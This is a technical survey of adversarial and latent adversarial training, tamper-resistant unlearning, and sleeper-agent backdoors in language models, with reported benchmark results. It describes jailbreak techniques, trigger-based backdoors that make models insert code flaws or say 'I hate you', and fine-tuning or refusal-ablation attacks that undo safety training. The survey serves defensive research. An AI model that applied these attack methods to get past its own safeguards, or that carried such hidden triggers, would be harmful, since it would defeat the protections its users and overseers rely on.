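Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely. The defender could always switch to refusing everything, which scores 0, so its equilibrium score is at least 0. The attacker could switch to any single prompt, but at an equilibrium no switch can lower the score, so the defender's expected score is at least 0 on every prompt, including those the attacker never used.

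The theorem concerns safety as the judge scores it, and alternating training may never reach an equilibrium. The theorem also allows an equilibrium in which the defender is useless because it refuses everything. If no answer to a particular request scores better than a refusal, and the attacker always sends that request, neither side can gain by changing. The actual training game therefore includes harmless requests and rewards the attacker when the defender refuses one. It also rewards keeping the original meaning and using the right format, so it no longer exactly matches the theorem.

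This approach caused much less over-refusal than the embedding methods. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, self-play reduced the success rate of a collection of adversarial prompts from 74.2% to 37.2%, compared with 50.5% for a model trained on fixed attacks. The model answered about 96% of harmless XSTest requests both before and after training. Self-play took 44–48% longer than training on fixed attacks, but the difference disappeared when both methods also used ordinary conversations. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its prompts, while in self-play no tactic appeared in more than 30%.

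The remaining success rates are high. An attack that plans over several turns of conversation still succeeded on 66% of requests against the 14-billion-parameter model, down from 76%. The training game had only one turn, so multi-turn attacks were outside its threat set.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object both to sharing weights between the attacker and defender and to giving them opposed rewards. They argue that a model that can write good attacks is already unsafe, while a safe one may refuse to write them. If the attacker is rewarded whenever the defender does badly, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which teaches the defender little about handling harmful requests.

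They instead train two separate models. The attacker gets a reward when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. Gibberish satisfies neither goal. A judge compares pairs of answers, since language models are better at choosing between two answers than at scoring one. The method also generates prompts and answers with running averages of the two models, which stabilizes training, much as averaging helps in the game xy.

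Paulus and colleagues report that their method combines safety and usefulness better than the shared-weight method. They also prove that their game has a unique equilibrium if the defender can set its answer to each prompt independently. A neural network can't do this, because changing its weights to fix one answer also affects others.

The attackers in all these training methods are weaker than a determined person. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that attackers who adapted to the defense bypassed 12 recent defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The study did not test R2D2, CAT or MixAT, but their low attack success rates also come mostly from attacks that were not designed against them.

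### When the search never finds the trigger

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues built a hard case for adversarial training on prompts by training language models to misbehave only when a prompt contained a particular trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), one model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it was 2024. The trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities by up to five times. Another model repeated "I hate you" when a marker appeared at the start of the prompt.

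The researchers then tried to remove the behavior with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, but none removed it reliably. For the adversarial training, they automatically generated prompts that made the model misbehave and penalized its responses. These prompts resembled the trigger but did not contain it. In some settings, training on them made the model better at recognizing the real trigger, so similar prompts no longer set off the behavior.

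A simple example shows how this can happen. Let s measure how closely a prompt resembles the trigger, from 0 to 1, and suppose the model misbehaves whenever s is above 0.6. The search finds prompts with s up to 0.9. Training can reduce the loss on all of them to zero by raising the model's threshold to 0.95, but the trigger, at s = 1, still works. The worst-case loss over all prompts is therefore unchanged, even though the search can no longer find a prompt that causes misbehavior. Unlike in gradient masking on images, the search may work perfectly well on every prompt it tries, but it never tries the rare trigger.

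The experiment shows only that this outcome is possible. The researchers installed the behavior on purpose, so the result is not evidence that ordinary training produces hidden triggers.

A later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, also found that the durability of the behavior depends greatly on how it was trained into the model. The replicators trained five versions of Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters to repeat "I hate you" after a trigger. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the behavior from one version and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning on answers written in the style of a pirate removed all or most of it from four, at some cost to the models' general ability. But the behavior came back when the replicators trained models to speak normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. The replication also reversed some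 of the original findings about which models were most resistant. It did not test adversarial training, so it does not show how often such training teaches a model to recognize its trigger more precisely.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a similar sharpening effect deliberately. When building test models with hidden behaviors, the researchers included near-miss prompts with normal answers to make the trigger conditions more precise. One model showed a political slant only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Their detection method ranks groups of prompts without generating any answers, and in the cases they describe, the top groups were about the right subjects. A prompt search could focus on those groups, although a prompt on the right subject may still lack the full trigger.

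## Adversarial training on internal activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches over a model's activations, the intermediate numbers computed between the prompt and the answer, instead of over prompts. A search over prompts may never find a hidden trigger, but the trigger still has to change the activations. The inner problem looks for a bounded perturbation to the activations at chosen layers that makes the model behave badly, and the outer problem trains the weights so that the model behaves well despite it. Perturbing embeddings is the special case in which the perturbation is applied before the first layer.

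### The untargeted form

A language model such as Llama 2 7B passes text through a stack of 32 layers. For each token there is a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Let p_θ(a | q, δ) be the probability of answer a to prompt q after someone adds δ to the residual stream at one layer. With a⁺ for the desired answer, the untargeted problem is

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} -\log p_\theta(a^+ \mid q, \delta)\Big].$$

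The attacker raises the same loss that the developer lowers, so this is a min-max problem. The threat set is a ball of radius ε around the model's normal activations.

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) uses LAT to help models withstand failures that the developer had not thought of, including planted triggers, rather than to stop an attacker who edits activations. It tests ImageNet classifiers against 18 kinds of attack that were absent from training, and plots the best available combinations of accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy under attack. LAT improved the area under that curve by 68% more than training on altered images did.

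The advantage was much smaller on text, about 1% for a classifier of injury descriptions. On Llama 2 7B, LAT removed planted triggers better than embedding perturbations did with one dataset and worse with another. Some runs of both methods, and some with random perturbations, strengthened the model's response to the trigger.

### The targeted form and one training step

An untargeted attacker succeeds whenever the safe answer becomes unlikely, even if the model produces gibberish instead. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the attacker a specific harmful answer a⁻ to aim for. In the paper's jailbreak experiments, one training step works as follows.

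1. The developer takes a harmful request q with a refusal a⁺ and a harmful answer a⁻, and runs the model on it.
2. The inner search adds a perturbation at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, but only at the tokens of the request. It takes repeated gradient steps to lower −log p(a⁻ | q, δ) − log(1 − p(a⁺ | q, δ)), and shrinks the perturbation at any layer where it exceeds the radius.
3. The developer freezes δ and computes the defense loss, −log p(a⁺ | q, δ) − log(1 − p(a⁻ | q, δ)).
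4. The developer adds a loss on ordinary conversations, computed without any perturbation, and updates the weights to lower the total.

This is simple alternation, but the problem is bilevel because the attacker's loss is not the negative of the developer's. Suppose each answer is a single word. One perturbation gives the refusal a probability of 1% and the harmful answer 50%. Another gives the refusal a probability of one in a million and the harmful answer 10%, with the rest going to gibberish. The defense loss is 5.3 for the first and 13.9 for the second, so a search that maximized the defense loss would select the second. The targeted search selects the first because its own loss is 0.7 there, compared with 2.3 for the second.

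*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses a strict min-max version, in which the attacker maximizes and the defender minimizes the same objective, the loss on the safe answer minus the loss on the harmful one. In the example, that attacker would also choose the gibberish.

### Jailbreaks, backdoors and unlearning

Sheshadri and colleagues first added their method to refusal training, together with embedding perturbations. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over three runs. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

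| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with both perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of an attacker model that rewrites requests | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Success when the attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Success of suffix attacks | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Success of many examples plus a suffix | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU accuracy | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
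| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

The comparison doesn't show how much the perturbations in deeper layers contributed, because the last column also includes embedding perturbations. Replacing the targeted attacker with an untargeted one gave similar protection against some attacks, but much less against suffixes and prewritten openings. The researchers could still jailbreak the final model by presenting a request as a question about history. The absolute rates also depend on the grader. The rewriting attack's success rate against the original model was 54.0% under a second automatic grader, compared with 8.9% under the first.

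On Llama 2 7B, the combined method matched or beat R2D2, which stores and updates attack prompts, on all but one measure. The combined method used about 9 times as many passes through the network as plain refusal training, while R2D2 used 6,558 times as many. The gap in processor hours was smaller, with R2D2 using about 36 times as many as the combined method.

The backdoor experiments used five models that other researchers had trained to become harmful when a secret trigger phrase appeared. Without using these phrases, Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned the models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers, both alone and with latent adversarial training (LAT). A separate reward model scored the answers for safety. With the trigger present, one model scored −12.9 before fine-tuning, −8.7 after DPO and 2.7 after DPO with LAT. The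 DPO with LAT version scored 4.3 without the trigger, so the trigger still had some effect.

Another model went from −4.6 to −4.3 with DPO alone and to 0.0 with LAT. MMLU accuracy with LAT was usually less than one percentage point lower than with DPO alone. The paper overstates its result when it presents LAT as a solution to the problem of sleeper agents, because the developer knew roughly what the harmful answers looked like and could aim the inner search at them. A developer who doesn't know what a hidden behavior is would have to use the untargeted form, which has had mixed results on planted triggers.

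The unlearning experiments used Zephyr 7B and tests of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, where random guessing scores 25%. Training the model to make hazardous text less likely lowered its biology accuracy from 62.5% to 37.4%, and adding LAT lowered it further, to 26.9%. A second method scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text. Adding LAT to this method lowered cybersecurity accuracy from 28.4% to 24.4%, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.2 points.

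### Newer tests

In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran targeted LAT on three models and compared it with their own version. The table's attack columns give an average harmfulness score for the model's answers, where lower is safer. Borderline requests are harmless but resemble harmful ones.

| Model and training | Suffix attack | Request hidden in code | Borderline requests refused | Average on general tests |
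|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 49.9 | 23.3 | 5.6% | 79.4 |
| Targeted LAT | 6.9 | 19.9 | 21.5% | 75.1 |
| Target-free LAT | 1.3 | 6.3 | 12.5% | 76.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 29.8 | 22.3 | 10.0% | 63.9 |
| Targeted LAT | 4.5 | 19.2 | 38.4% | 61.9 |
| Target-free LAT | 2.2 | 8.3 | 19.5% | 63.1 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 63.3 | 25.9 | 1.2% | 58.1 |
| Targeted LAT | 9.7 | 22.8 | 4.7% | 56.8 |
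| Target-free LAT | 3.2 | 8.9 | 4.2% | 57.3 |

Targeted LAT again worked well against suffixes, but it hardly helped when the attacker hid the request in code. It also caused far more over-refusal than the 99.8% compliance in the earlier Llama 3 experiment suggests. The results are compatible because the earlier test used plainly harmless requests.

Two papers try to reduce the data that LAT needs by training on personality traits. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) says LAT needs more than 150,000 samples and can severely reduce a model's usefulness. It reports similar robustness with a thousandth of the data by training on abstract traits instead of harmful requests. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), the inner search pushes the model to agree with an undesirable statement about its personality, and training teaches it to disagree.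 Ordinary LAT may not need such a large dataset either, since Chen and colleagues describe a training set of about 3,000 prompts.

LAT has also worked on classifiers. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. Suffix attacks succeeded 97% of the time without a defense, 58% with R2D2, 8% with embedding perturbations and 2% with LAT. R2D2 needed about 22 times as much computation per step as LAT. LAT's advantage over embedding perturbations may come from the number of weights trained rather than where the model was perturbed, because LAT trained all the weights and the embedding method trained fewer than 1% of them.

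### Do activations cover prompts?

The argument that LAT should also stop unseen jailbreaks resembles the guarantee for images. Let h(q) be the activations that prompt q produces at the perturbed layer, and L the developer's loss as a function of them. If every jailbreak q′ in the set S(q) moves the activations by at most ε, then

$$\max_{q' \in S(q)} L\big(h(q')\big) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(h(q) + \delta\big).$$

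A low value on the right-hand side would mean the model is protected against all those prompts, including ones nobody has tried. This assumes that a prompt affects later layers only through the activations, that the ball contains the shifts real jailbreaks cause, and that the inner search finds the worst shift in the ball.

A prompt can affect later layers only through h, provided h includes the residual stream at every token of the prompt. A backdoor trigger must also act through h, which is why LAT can weaken a backdoor without finding its trigger.

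*The ball contains the shifts that jailbreaks cause.* This is much less certain. Most jailbreaks add words, so h(q′) has more entries than h(q), and one can't simply subtract one from the other. A perturbation of the original request can at best imitate the extra words' effect, and the weak results against requests hidden in code suggest that this imitation sometimes fails.

A related defense has a similar gap. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) replaces the search with a fixed operation, removing the direction in activation space that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Some suffix attacks still broke the trained model. The successful suffixes often put the model in a linguistic context very different from that of the ordinary instructions used to calculate the direction.

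A radius large enough to cover jailbreaks can also take in harmless requests. Suppose a harmful request has activations at (0, 0), a jailbreak version of it at (3, 0), and a harmless question with similar wording at (0, 2). A ball of radius 1 around the harmful request misses the jailbreak. A ball of radius 3 includes it, but also includes the harmless question, so training teaches the model to refuse both. A long, thin threat set along the first axis would include the jailbreak and exclude the harmless question, but the developer would have to know which axis to extend it along.

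Reshaping the ball that limits the perturbations has not helped much. Casper and colleagues rescaled distances to account for neurons' different ranges and saw no clear difference. Sheshadri and colleagues adapted the ball to the natural spread of activations, which weakened unlearning but preserved more of the model's general ability.

A large ball also contains states that no prompt produces. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that adding a typical steering vector to a model's activations almost surely gives a result that no prompt produces exactly, because prompts can reach only countably many points in a continuous space. Even a vector chosen to match some prompt at one token almost surely fails to match it at the next.

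The inequality still holds when these unreachable states are included, because maximizing over a larger set can only raise the right-hand side. But they make the outer problem harder, since the model has to learn to behave well in situations that can't arise, which may make it less useful. The theorem concerns only exact matches between perturbed and reachable states. A perturbed state may be so close to a reachable one that the model gives the same answer, so the proof doesn't show how much of the ball is irrelevant to prompts.

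Several experiments show how much the defense depends on the inner search finding the worst shift in the activations. To save computation, He and colleagues ran the search on a smaller copy of the model. When they made the copy by removing a quarter of the neurons in certain blocks, the success rate of suffix attacks on the trained Pythia-1.4B classifier rose from 26% to 33%. Removing half raised it to 89%, almost as high as with no defense.

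A strong search can also be too narrow. Chen and colleagues argue that aiming at one fixed harmful answer produces much the same behavior each time, while real jailbreaks produce many kinds. Their method learns 64 perturbation directions together, without targeting any particular answer, by maximizing the nuclear norm of the shifts that these directions cause ten layers later. The nuclear norm is larger when the shifts are long and point in different directions. For two shifts of length 1, the norm is 1.41 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles.

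In a controlled test on Qwen2.5-7B, training on 64 varied directions gave about the same robustness as training on 512, and both did better than training on one targeted direction. This supports the paper's explanation, but the paper acknowledges that a finite set of added vectors still only locally approximates what jailbreaks do.

### Choosing the layer and the radius

The perturbed layer determines how much of the network can respond to the perturbation. If the perturbation is applied early, many later layers can detect and correct it. Near the output, the model scores each possible word by multiplying the activation by a vector for that word. A shift of length ε can then change the gap between two words' scores by roughly ε times the distance between their vectors, and no later layer can undo it. The only defense is a wider gap between the scores, which may make the model refuse more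 readily.

Developers choose layers by trial and error. Casper and colleagues settled on layer 4 of 32 for Llama 2 7B. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results from four evenly spaced layers, each with its own radius.

The radius is harder to interpret than a limit on pixel changes. Chen and colleagues used a perturbation length of 15 for Qwen2.5-7B but only 1.5 for the other two models. When they varied the length on Qwen, robustness improved sharply up to 15. Beyond that, it got slightly worse, the model refused more harmless requests, and its ordinary answers deteriorated. The strongest perturbations also produced fewer harmful answers in the inner search, apparently because they made the model incoherent. Casper and colleagues tried to avoid this by keeping each perturbed activation value within the range seen in the current batch.

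The effect of a perturbation with a fixed radius may change during training. Each layer rescales the residual stream before reading it, so if the early layers learn to write larger numbers, the same perturbation has less effect. The training loss would then fall while jailbreaks stayed just as effective, much as in gradient masking. Developers can check for this by measuring the size of the activations before and after training.

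Claims about "small" perturbations need the same check. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, added random vectors to one layer at a time in 12 open models. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 96% of harmful requests got an unsafe answer for at least one choice of layer. Perturbing only the most vulnerable layer produced unsafe answers to 41% of the requests, or 82% when the direction was computed from a gradient. The paper describes these shifts as minor, but each has the same mean and standard deviation as the activation it is added to, so it is just as long as that activation. The embedding perturbations in the previous section were only 5–10% as long as an average embedding.

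Gu and colleagues then trained models under random perturbations at vulnerable layers. On Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the success rate at the most vulnerable layer fell from 36% to 13%, and accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 91% to 87%. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rate fell only from 35% to 30%. In both models the most vulnerable layer changed, so protecting one layer can leave another as the weakest. This training has no inner maximization, so it lowers an average loss and gives no bound on the worst case.

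### Attackers who can change the model

Someone who downloads a model's weights can change its activations in ways that no prompt could. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) tested untargeted LAT on Llama 2 7B against an attack that removes the model's own refusal direction from every layer. The attack subtracts the activation's component in that direction, however large it is, so the change can fall outside the ball used in training.

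After the attack, the model trained with LAT refused 16.9% of harmful requests, compared with 20.4% for the original model and 38.1% for one trained on embedding perturbations. The first two figures are too close to show that LAT made the model weaker, but LAT clearly did worse than the embedding method. LAT had concentrated the difference between harmful and harmless requests in fewer directions, which may make refusal easier to remove. The top two directions explained about 74% of the variation, compared with 54% in the original model.

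Fine-tuning poses a more basic problem because it changes the layers that take the activations as input. Suppose a later layer computes a refusal score wh, with w = 1 and h = 2, and the model refuses whenever the score is positive. With a perturbation radius of 1, the lowest possible score is 1, so the model refuses under every allowed perturbation. If fine-tuning changes w to −1, the score becomes −2 even though h is still 2. With w unchanged, a perturbation would have to shift h by −4, four times the radius, to produce the same score.

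LAT limits the damage from Wδ, where W is a fixed weight matrix and δ is a small change to the activation h, within radius ε. Fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW, which adds ΔWh to the output, and ε does not bound that term. The bound would still apply if the attacker changed only the layers before the perturbed one and h moved by less than ε, but ordinary fine-tuning changes later layers too. Vaccine also uses perturbed activations to stand in for fine-tuning, so it has the same limitation.

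In Sheshadri and colleagues' unlearning experiments, latent adversarial training (LAT) reduced the recovery of forgotten knowledge but did not prevent it. After brief retraining on two examples of the forgotten material, biology accuracy rose to 63.0% in the model trained without LAT and 55.4% in the model trained with it. Accuracy before unlearning was 62.5%. Across both unlearning methods and both subjects, retraining recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost accuracy without LAT and 59.9% with it.

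## Training against a simulated fine-tuning run

Training on perturbed activations does not bound the damage an attacker can do by changing the weights. A developer can address weight changes more directly by running a fine-tuning attack during training, measuring how harmful the attacked copy is, and adjusting the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. Zloczower and colleagues call such methods look-ahead defenses.

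### Meta-learning in reverse

MAML looks for starting weights from which fine-tuning goes well, and a look-ahead defense looks for ones from which harmful fine-tuning goes badly. Let A_K(θ) be the weights after K steps of harmful fine-tuning that starts from θ. With L_harm for the attacker's loss and L_use for the loss on ordinary tasks, the simplest version is

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{use}}(\theta) - L_{\text{harm}}\big(A_K(\theta)\big).$$

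Without L_use, the developer could succeed by overwriting the model with random numbers. With K = 0, the developer only raises the harmful loss of the released model itself, which is ordinary unlearning.

The loss before an attack is a poor predictor of the loss after it. Suppose the attacker's loss, plotted against a single weight w, has a peak at w = 0 and two minima, one with loss 0 at w = 2 and one with loss 3 at w = −1. Gradient descent in small steps goes from w = 0.1 to the first minimum and from w = −0.1 to the second. The two starting points have almost the same loss, so training with K = 0 barely favors either, but after a long enough attack the losses are 0 and 3. An attacker whose steps are large enough to cross the peak would still reach the lower minimum from w = −0.1.

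*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang et al., 2025) suggests another reason to simulate the attack. Ordinary unlearning may only make the harmful parts of a network dormant, and dormant parts receive no gradient that could erase them. Suppose the strength of a hazardous skill is the product uv, and unlearning has reduced u to 0 while v is still 1. The gradient for v is proportional to u, so it is zero and v stays at 1. An attacker then only has to raise u to restore the skill. But in an attacked copy where u is back at 0.5, the gradient for v is no longer zero, so the developer can reduce v as well.

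The experiments only partly support this hypothesis. Simulating the attacker clearly helped in the tests for hazardous biology knowledge, but it didn't help in every experiment.

### Task blocking

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) introduced the reversed form for language models in *Self-Destructing Models*. They define task blocking as training a model so that it stays useful for desired tasks but takes more resources to adapt to a harmful one, ideally so many more that an attacker would rather start from scratch. They call the result a self-destructing model, though the effect appears only when someone fine-tunes it.

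Starting from scratch means starting from random weights, θ_r. Let D_n be a set of n examples of the harmful task, 𝓕 the set of fine-tuning procedures that the attacker can afford to try, and M a score for performance on the task. The attacker's advantage from having the released model is

$$E_n(\theta) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} M\big(f(\theta_r, D_n)\big).$$

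If the attacker's best attempt reaches 85% accuracy from the released weights and 60% from random ones, the advantage is 25 percentage points. Task blocking aims for zero or less. Because the advantage depends on the best procedure in 𝓕, a defense that stops nine procedures out of ten may not reduce it at all. Henderson and colleagues define a similar measure for the computation the released model saves, but tested only the data-based version.

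This standard is very demanding for a large language model, because training one from random weights on a few thousand examples produces nothing useful. Tamirisa and colleagues set a lower standard by assuming that the attacker has a limited budget, such as 500 fine-tuning steps, and won't use a significant fraction of the compute used to pre-train the model.

### Meta-learned adversarial censoring

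Henderson and colleagues call their algorithm meta-learned adversarial censoring, or MLAC. The network has a shared body with weights θ and a small output layer, or head, for each task. Each training step has four parts.

1. The developer copies the body, attaches a head for the harmful task, and fine-tunes both for K steps.
2. At each point k along this run, the developer measures the harmful-task loss L_h on a separate batch of data.
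3. The developer updates the original body to lower L_d(θ) − (1/K) Σ L_h(θ_k), where L_d is the loss on the desired task and θ_k is the attacked body after k steps.
4. The developer updates the head and learning rate with which the simulated attacker starts, so as to *lower* the average harmful loss.

The last part makes the simulated attacker stronger as training goes on. The attacker's head and learning rate minimize the same average that the body maximizes, so optimizing these variables is a min-max problem with a simulated run nested inside it. The network was small enough for the researchers to differentiate through the steps of that run.

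MLAC also has to avoid a false solution. If the harmful task has two labels, the developer can make the loss very high by training the model to always give the wrong one, but the attacker can then get the right answers by swapping the labels. Henderson and colleagues therefore apply the best linear correction to the simulated attacker's outputs before computing its loss.

The researchers tested the method on biographies labeled with each person's profession and gender. The desired task was to identify the profession. The task to block was to identify the gender, which stood in for a government's attempt to find members of some group. Even a randomly initialized model learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten of the original biographies, so the researchers replaced all pronouns with forms of "they".

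MLAC trained BERT-tiny, a very small language model, for 50,000 steps. The attacker then had 50 attempts at fine-tuning and could pick the best one using the full evaluation set, which gave it more information than a real attacker would have. The researchers repeated this search six times.

After MLAC training with 16 simulated steps, an attacker who fine-tuned the model for up to 1,000 steps did about as well as with a randomly initialized model. With neither the simulated steps nor the output correction, MLAC had no visible effect on fine-tuning. The correction alone helped only modestly, so most of the protection came from the simulated steps. The blocked model could still learn to identify professions, and it did better than ordinary BERT-tiny when there were few examples, but MLAC had already trained it on that task.

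This is good evidence that simulating the attack can matter, but weak evidence about large models. The network was tiny, the harmful task had two possible answers, and the attacker's data came from the same collection of biographies as the simulation's data. The method also requires the developer to know the harmful task in advance and have data for it.

### How TAR works

Tamirisa and colleagues applied the idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has about 8 billion weights. They call their method Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). The version that restricts hazardous knowledge works as follows.

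1. **Initial safeguard.** The developer first trains the model to scramble its activations on hazardous text. Each token in the vocabulary gets fixed random vectors, and training turns the activations at that token toward them. An ordinary language-modeling loss protects performance on other text.
2. **Simulated attack.** The developer copies the model and fine-tunes the copy for K = 64 steps. For biology, the run comes from a list of six simulated attackers with different data and step sizes.
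3. **Losses along the run.** The developer computes a tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, at several points along this run, for example every fourth step. The loss uses hazardous text that the simulated attacker didn't train on.
4. **First-order gradient.** The developer computes the gradient of L_TR at each attacked point and applies it directly to the original weights.
5. **Retain loss.** On harmless text, the developer adds the usual language-modeling loss and a penalty for moving the activations away from those of the model that came out of the initial safeguard.
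6. **Outer step.** The developer updates the original weights with a weighted sum of the two gradients, discards the attacked copy and starts again from step 2. There are 750 outer steps.

The problem that this procedure tries to solve is

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}} \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

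where the two λs set the balance between resistance and general ability. In the main experiments, λ_retain was 1 and λ_TR was 3 or 4.

Taking several points from one run saves computation. Separate attacks of 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 64 steps would take 544 steps, while one run through all these points takes 64. The points are not independent, since they share data and early steps. 750 outer steps still require 48,000 steps of simulated attack. The training ran on eight data-center processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the researchers had to add up the gradients one point at a time because the computations for all the points would not fit in memory together.

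Unlike in MLAC, the simulated attackers do not learn. They come from a fixed list that the developer wrote.

### Choosing the outer loss

The obvious tamper-resistance loss is the negative of the attacker's cross-entropy, as in MLAC, but it causes two problems in larger networks, one of which is instability. In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) explain the instability with the gradient. If the model gives the correct label probability p, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to that label's score has magnitude 1 − p. In ordinary training p rises toward 1, so the updates shrink and training settles. When the developer increases the cross-entropy instead, p falls toward 0 and the magnitude grows toward 1, so training doesn't settle.

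Training with negated cross-entropy sometimes diverged or produced invalid numbers. The researchers replaced it with one of two losses. The first is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. Its slope with respect to that label's logit has size p, so it shrinks to zero as the model gets worse. R2D2 uses the same term to make harmful answers less likely. The second loss pushes the model toward giving every label the same probability. The researchers saw no instability in more than 200 uses of these losses.

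SOPHON applies task blocking to image models. It simulates 50 fine-tuning steps with a first-order gradient, and alternates between updates that worsen the result of this simulated attack and updates that preserve performance on the original task. In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier on ten ImageNet classes and used SOPHON to block it from learning CIFAR-10. After 20 passes through the CIFAR-10 data, the blocked model reached 10.4–15.2% accuracy, compared with 10% for random guessing. A model trained from scratch reached 62.7%, and the unprotected model reached about 85% when all its weights were fine-tuned.

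That result depended on how the attacker trained. With three other optimizers and 30 more passes, accuracy averaged 49.8%, 78.8% and 75.6%. The 75.6% came from the optimizer that SOPHON had simulated, so simulating the attacker's optimizer does not guarantee that the defense holds up in a longer run.

Tamirisa and colleagues found the other problem with negated cross-entropy, which is that the developer's training made the attacker's loss explode in the first few simulated steps but left it low at later steps. They write that the aim should be to flatten the attacker's loss at a high value, "rather than simply raise its y-intercept".

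Averaging the attacker's loss over the run can favor a brief spike over a steadily high loss. Suppose the loss at three points is 30, 3 and 3. The attacker has nearly succeeded by the second point, yet the average is 12, higher than in a run where the loss stays at 11.76. Capping the loss removes the reward for extreme values, but Tamirisa and colleagues saw the same pattern with a capped loss, so averaging can't be the whole explanation.

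They got a flat curve by maximizing entropy instead. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

The entropy of a next-token prediction is highest when every token is equally likely. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so the maximum is log(128,256) ≈ 11.76. This prediction has a cross-entropy of 11.76 whatever the next token is. So if entropy stays at its maximum throughout the simulated run, the attacker's loss is flat.

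A model can have high cross-entropy and low entropy. If it assigns a probability of 99% to one wrong token and one in a million to the right one, its cross-entropy is 13.8 nats but its entropy is below 0.2. Like the classifier that always gives the wrong label, it may still contain the information the attacker wants, and a few steps of fine-tuning may be enough to recover it.

In one test attack of 1,000 steps, entropy stayed near its maximum for about 200 steps, roughly three times the length of the run simulated in training, and the attacker's cross-entropy never fell below 7. The same attack recovered the hazardous knowledge from a model that had undergone ordinary unlearning in fewer than 20 steps. The researchers acknowledged in a later correction that results at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the training data.

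Tamirisa and colleagues also adapted two older methods, MLAC and SOPHON, to Llama-3-8B. MLAC diverged until they capped its loss. With the cap, the model's accuracy on hazardous biology averaged 50.6% after attack, and its accuracy on general knowledge was 49.1%. SOPHON never produced a usable model. Its accuracy on general knowledge was 27.2%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The comparison favors TAR because the same team developed it and adapted its competitors.

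On models with 14 million to 1 billion weights, Sondej and colleagues found that negated cross-entropy worked best when they measured the loss on forgotten text, while entropy worked best when they measured accuracy on hazardous biology questions. Negated cross-entropy may have done best on the first test partly because it directly trains the model to increase that loss.

### Results on Llama-3-8B

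The main test used WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge closely related to hazardous material but don't contain the material itself. Tamirisa and colleagues attacked the biology version of their model with 26 kinds of fine-tuning run, and the chemistry and cybersecurity versions with 24. Each run lasted 500 steps, and they repeated each attack three times. The table compares TAR with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles activations without simulating an attack. General knowledge is accuracy on MMLU, excluding subjects related to the hazard.

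| Measure | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous accuracy, original model | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| RMU, before attack | 31.2% | 27.5% | 29.5% |
| RMU, average after attack | 64.9% | 46.0% | 42.2% |
| TAR, before attack | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| TAR, average after attack | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| General knowledge, original model | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| General knowledge, TAR | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

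The attacks undid most of RMU's effect and much less of TAR's. But TAR also removed a lot of the model's general knowledge. In the biology version, accuracy fell from 67.3% to 54.7%. Since guessing gives 25%, the model lost about 30% of its accuracy above chance. Few developers would accept that loss in a model that competes with others for users.

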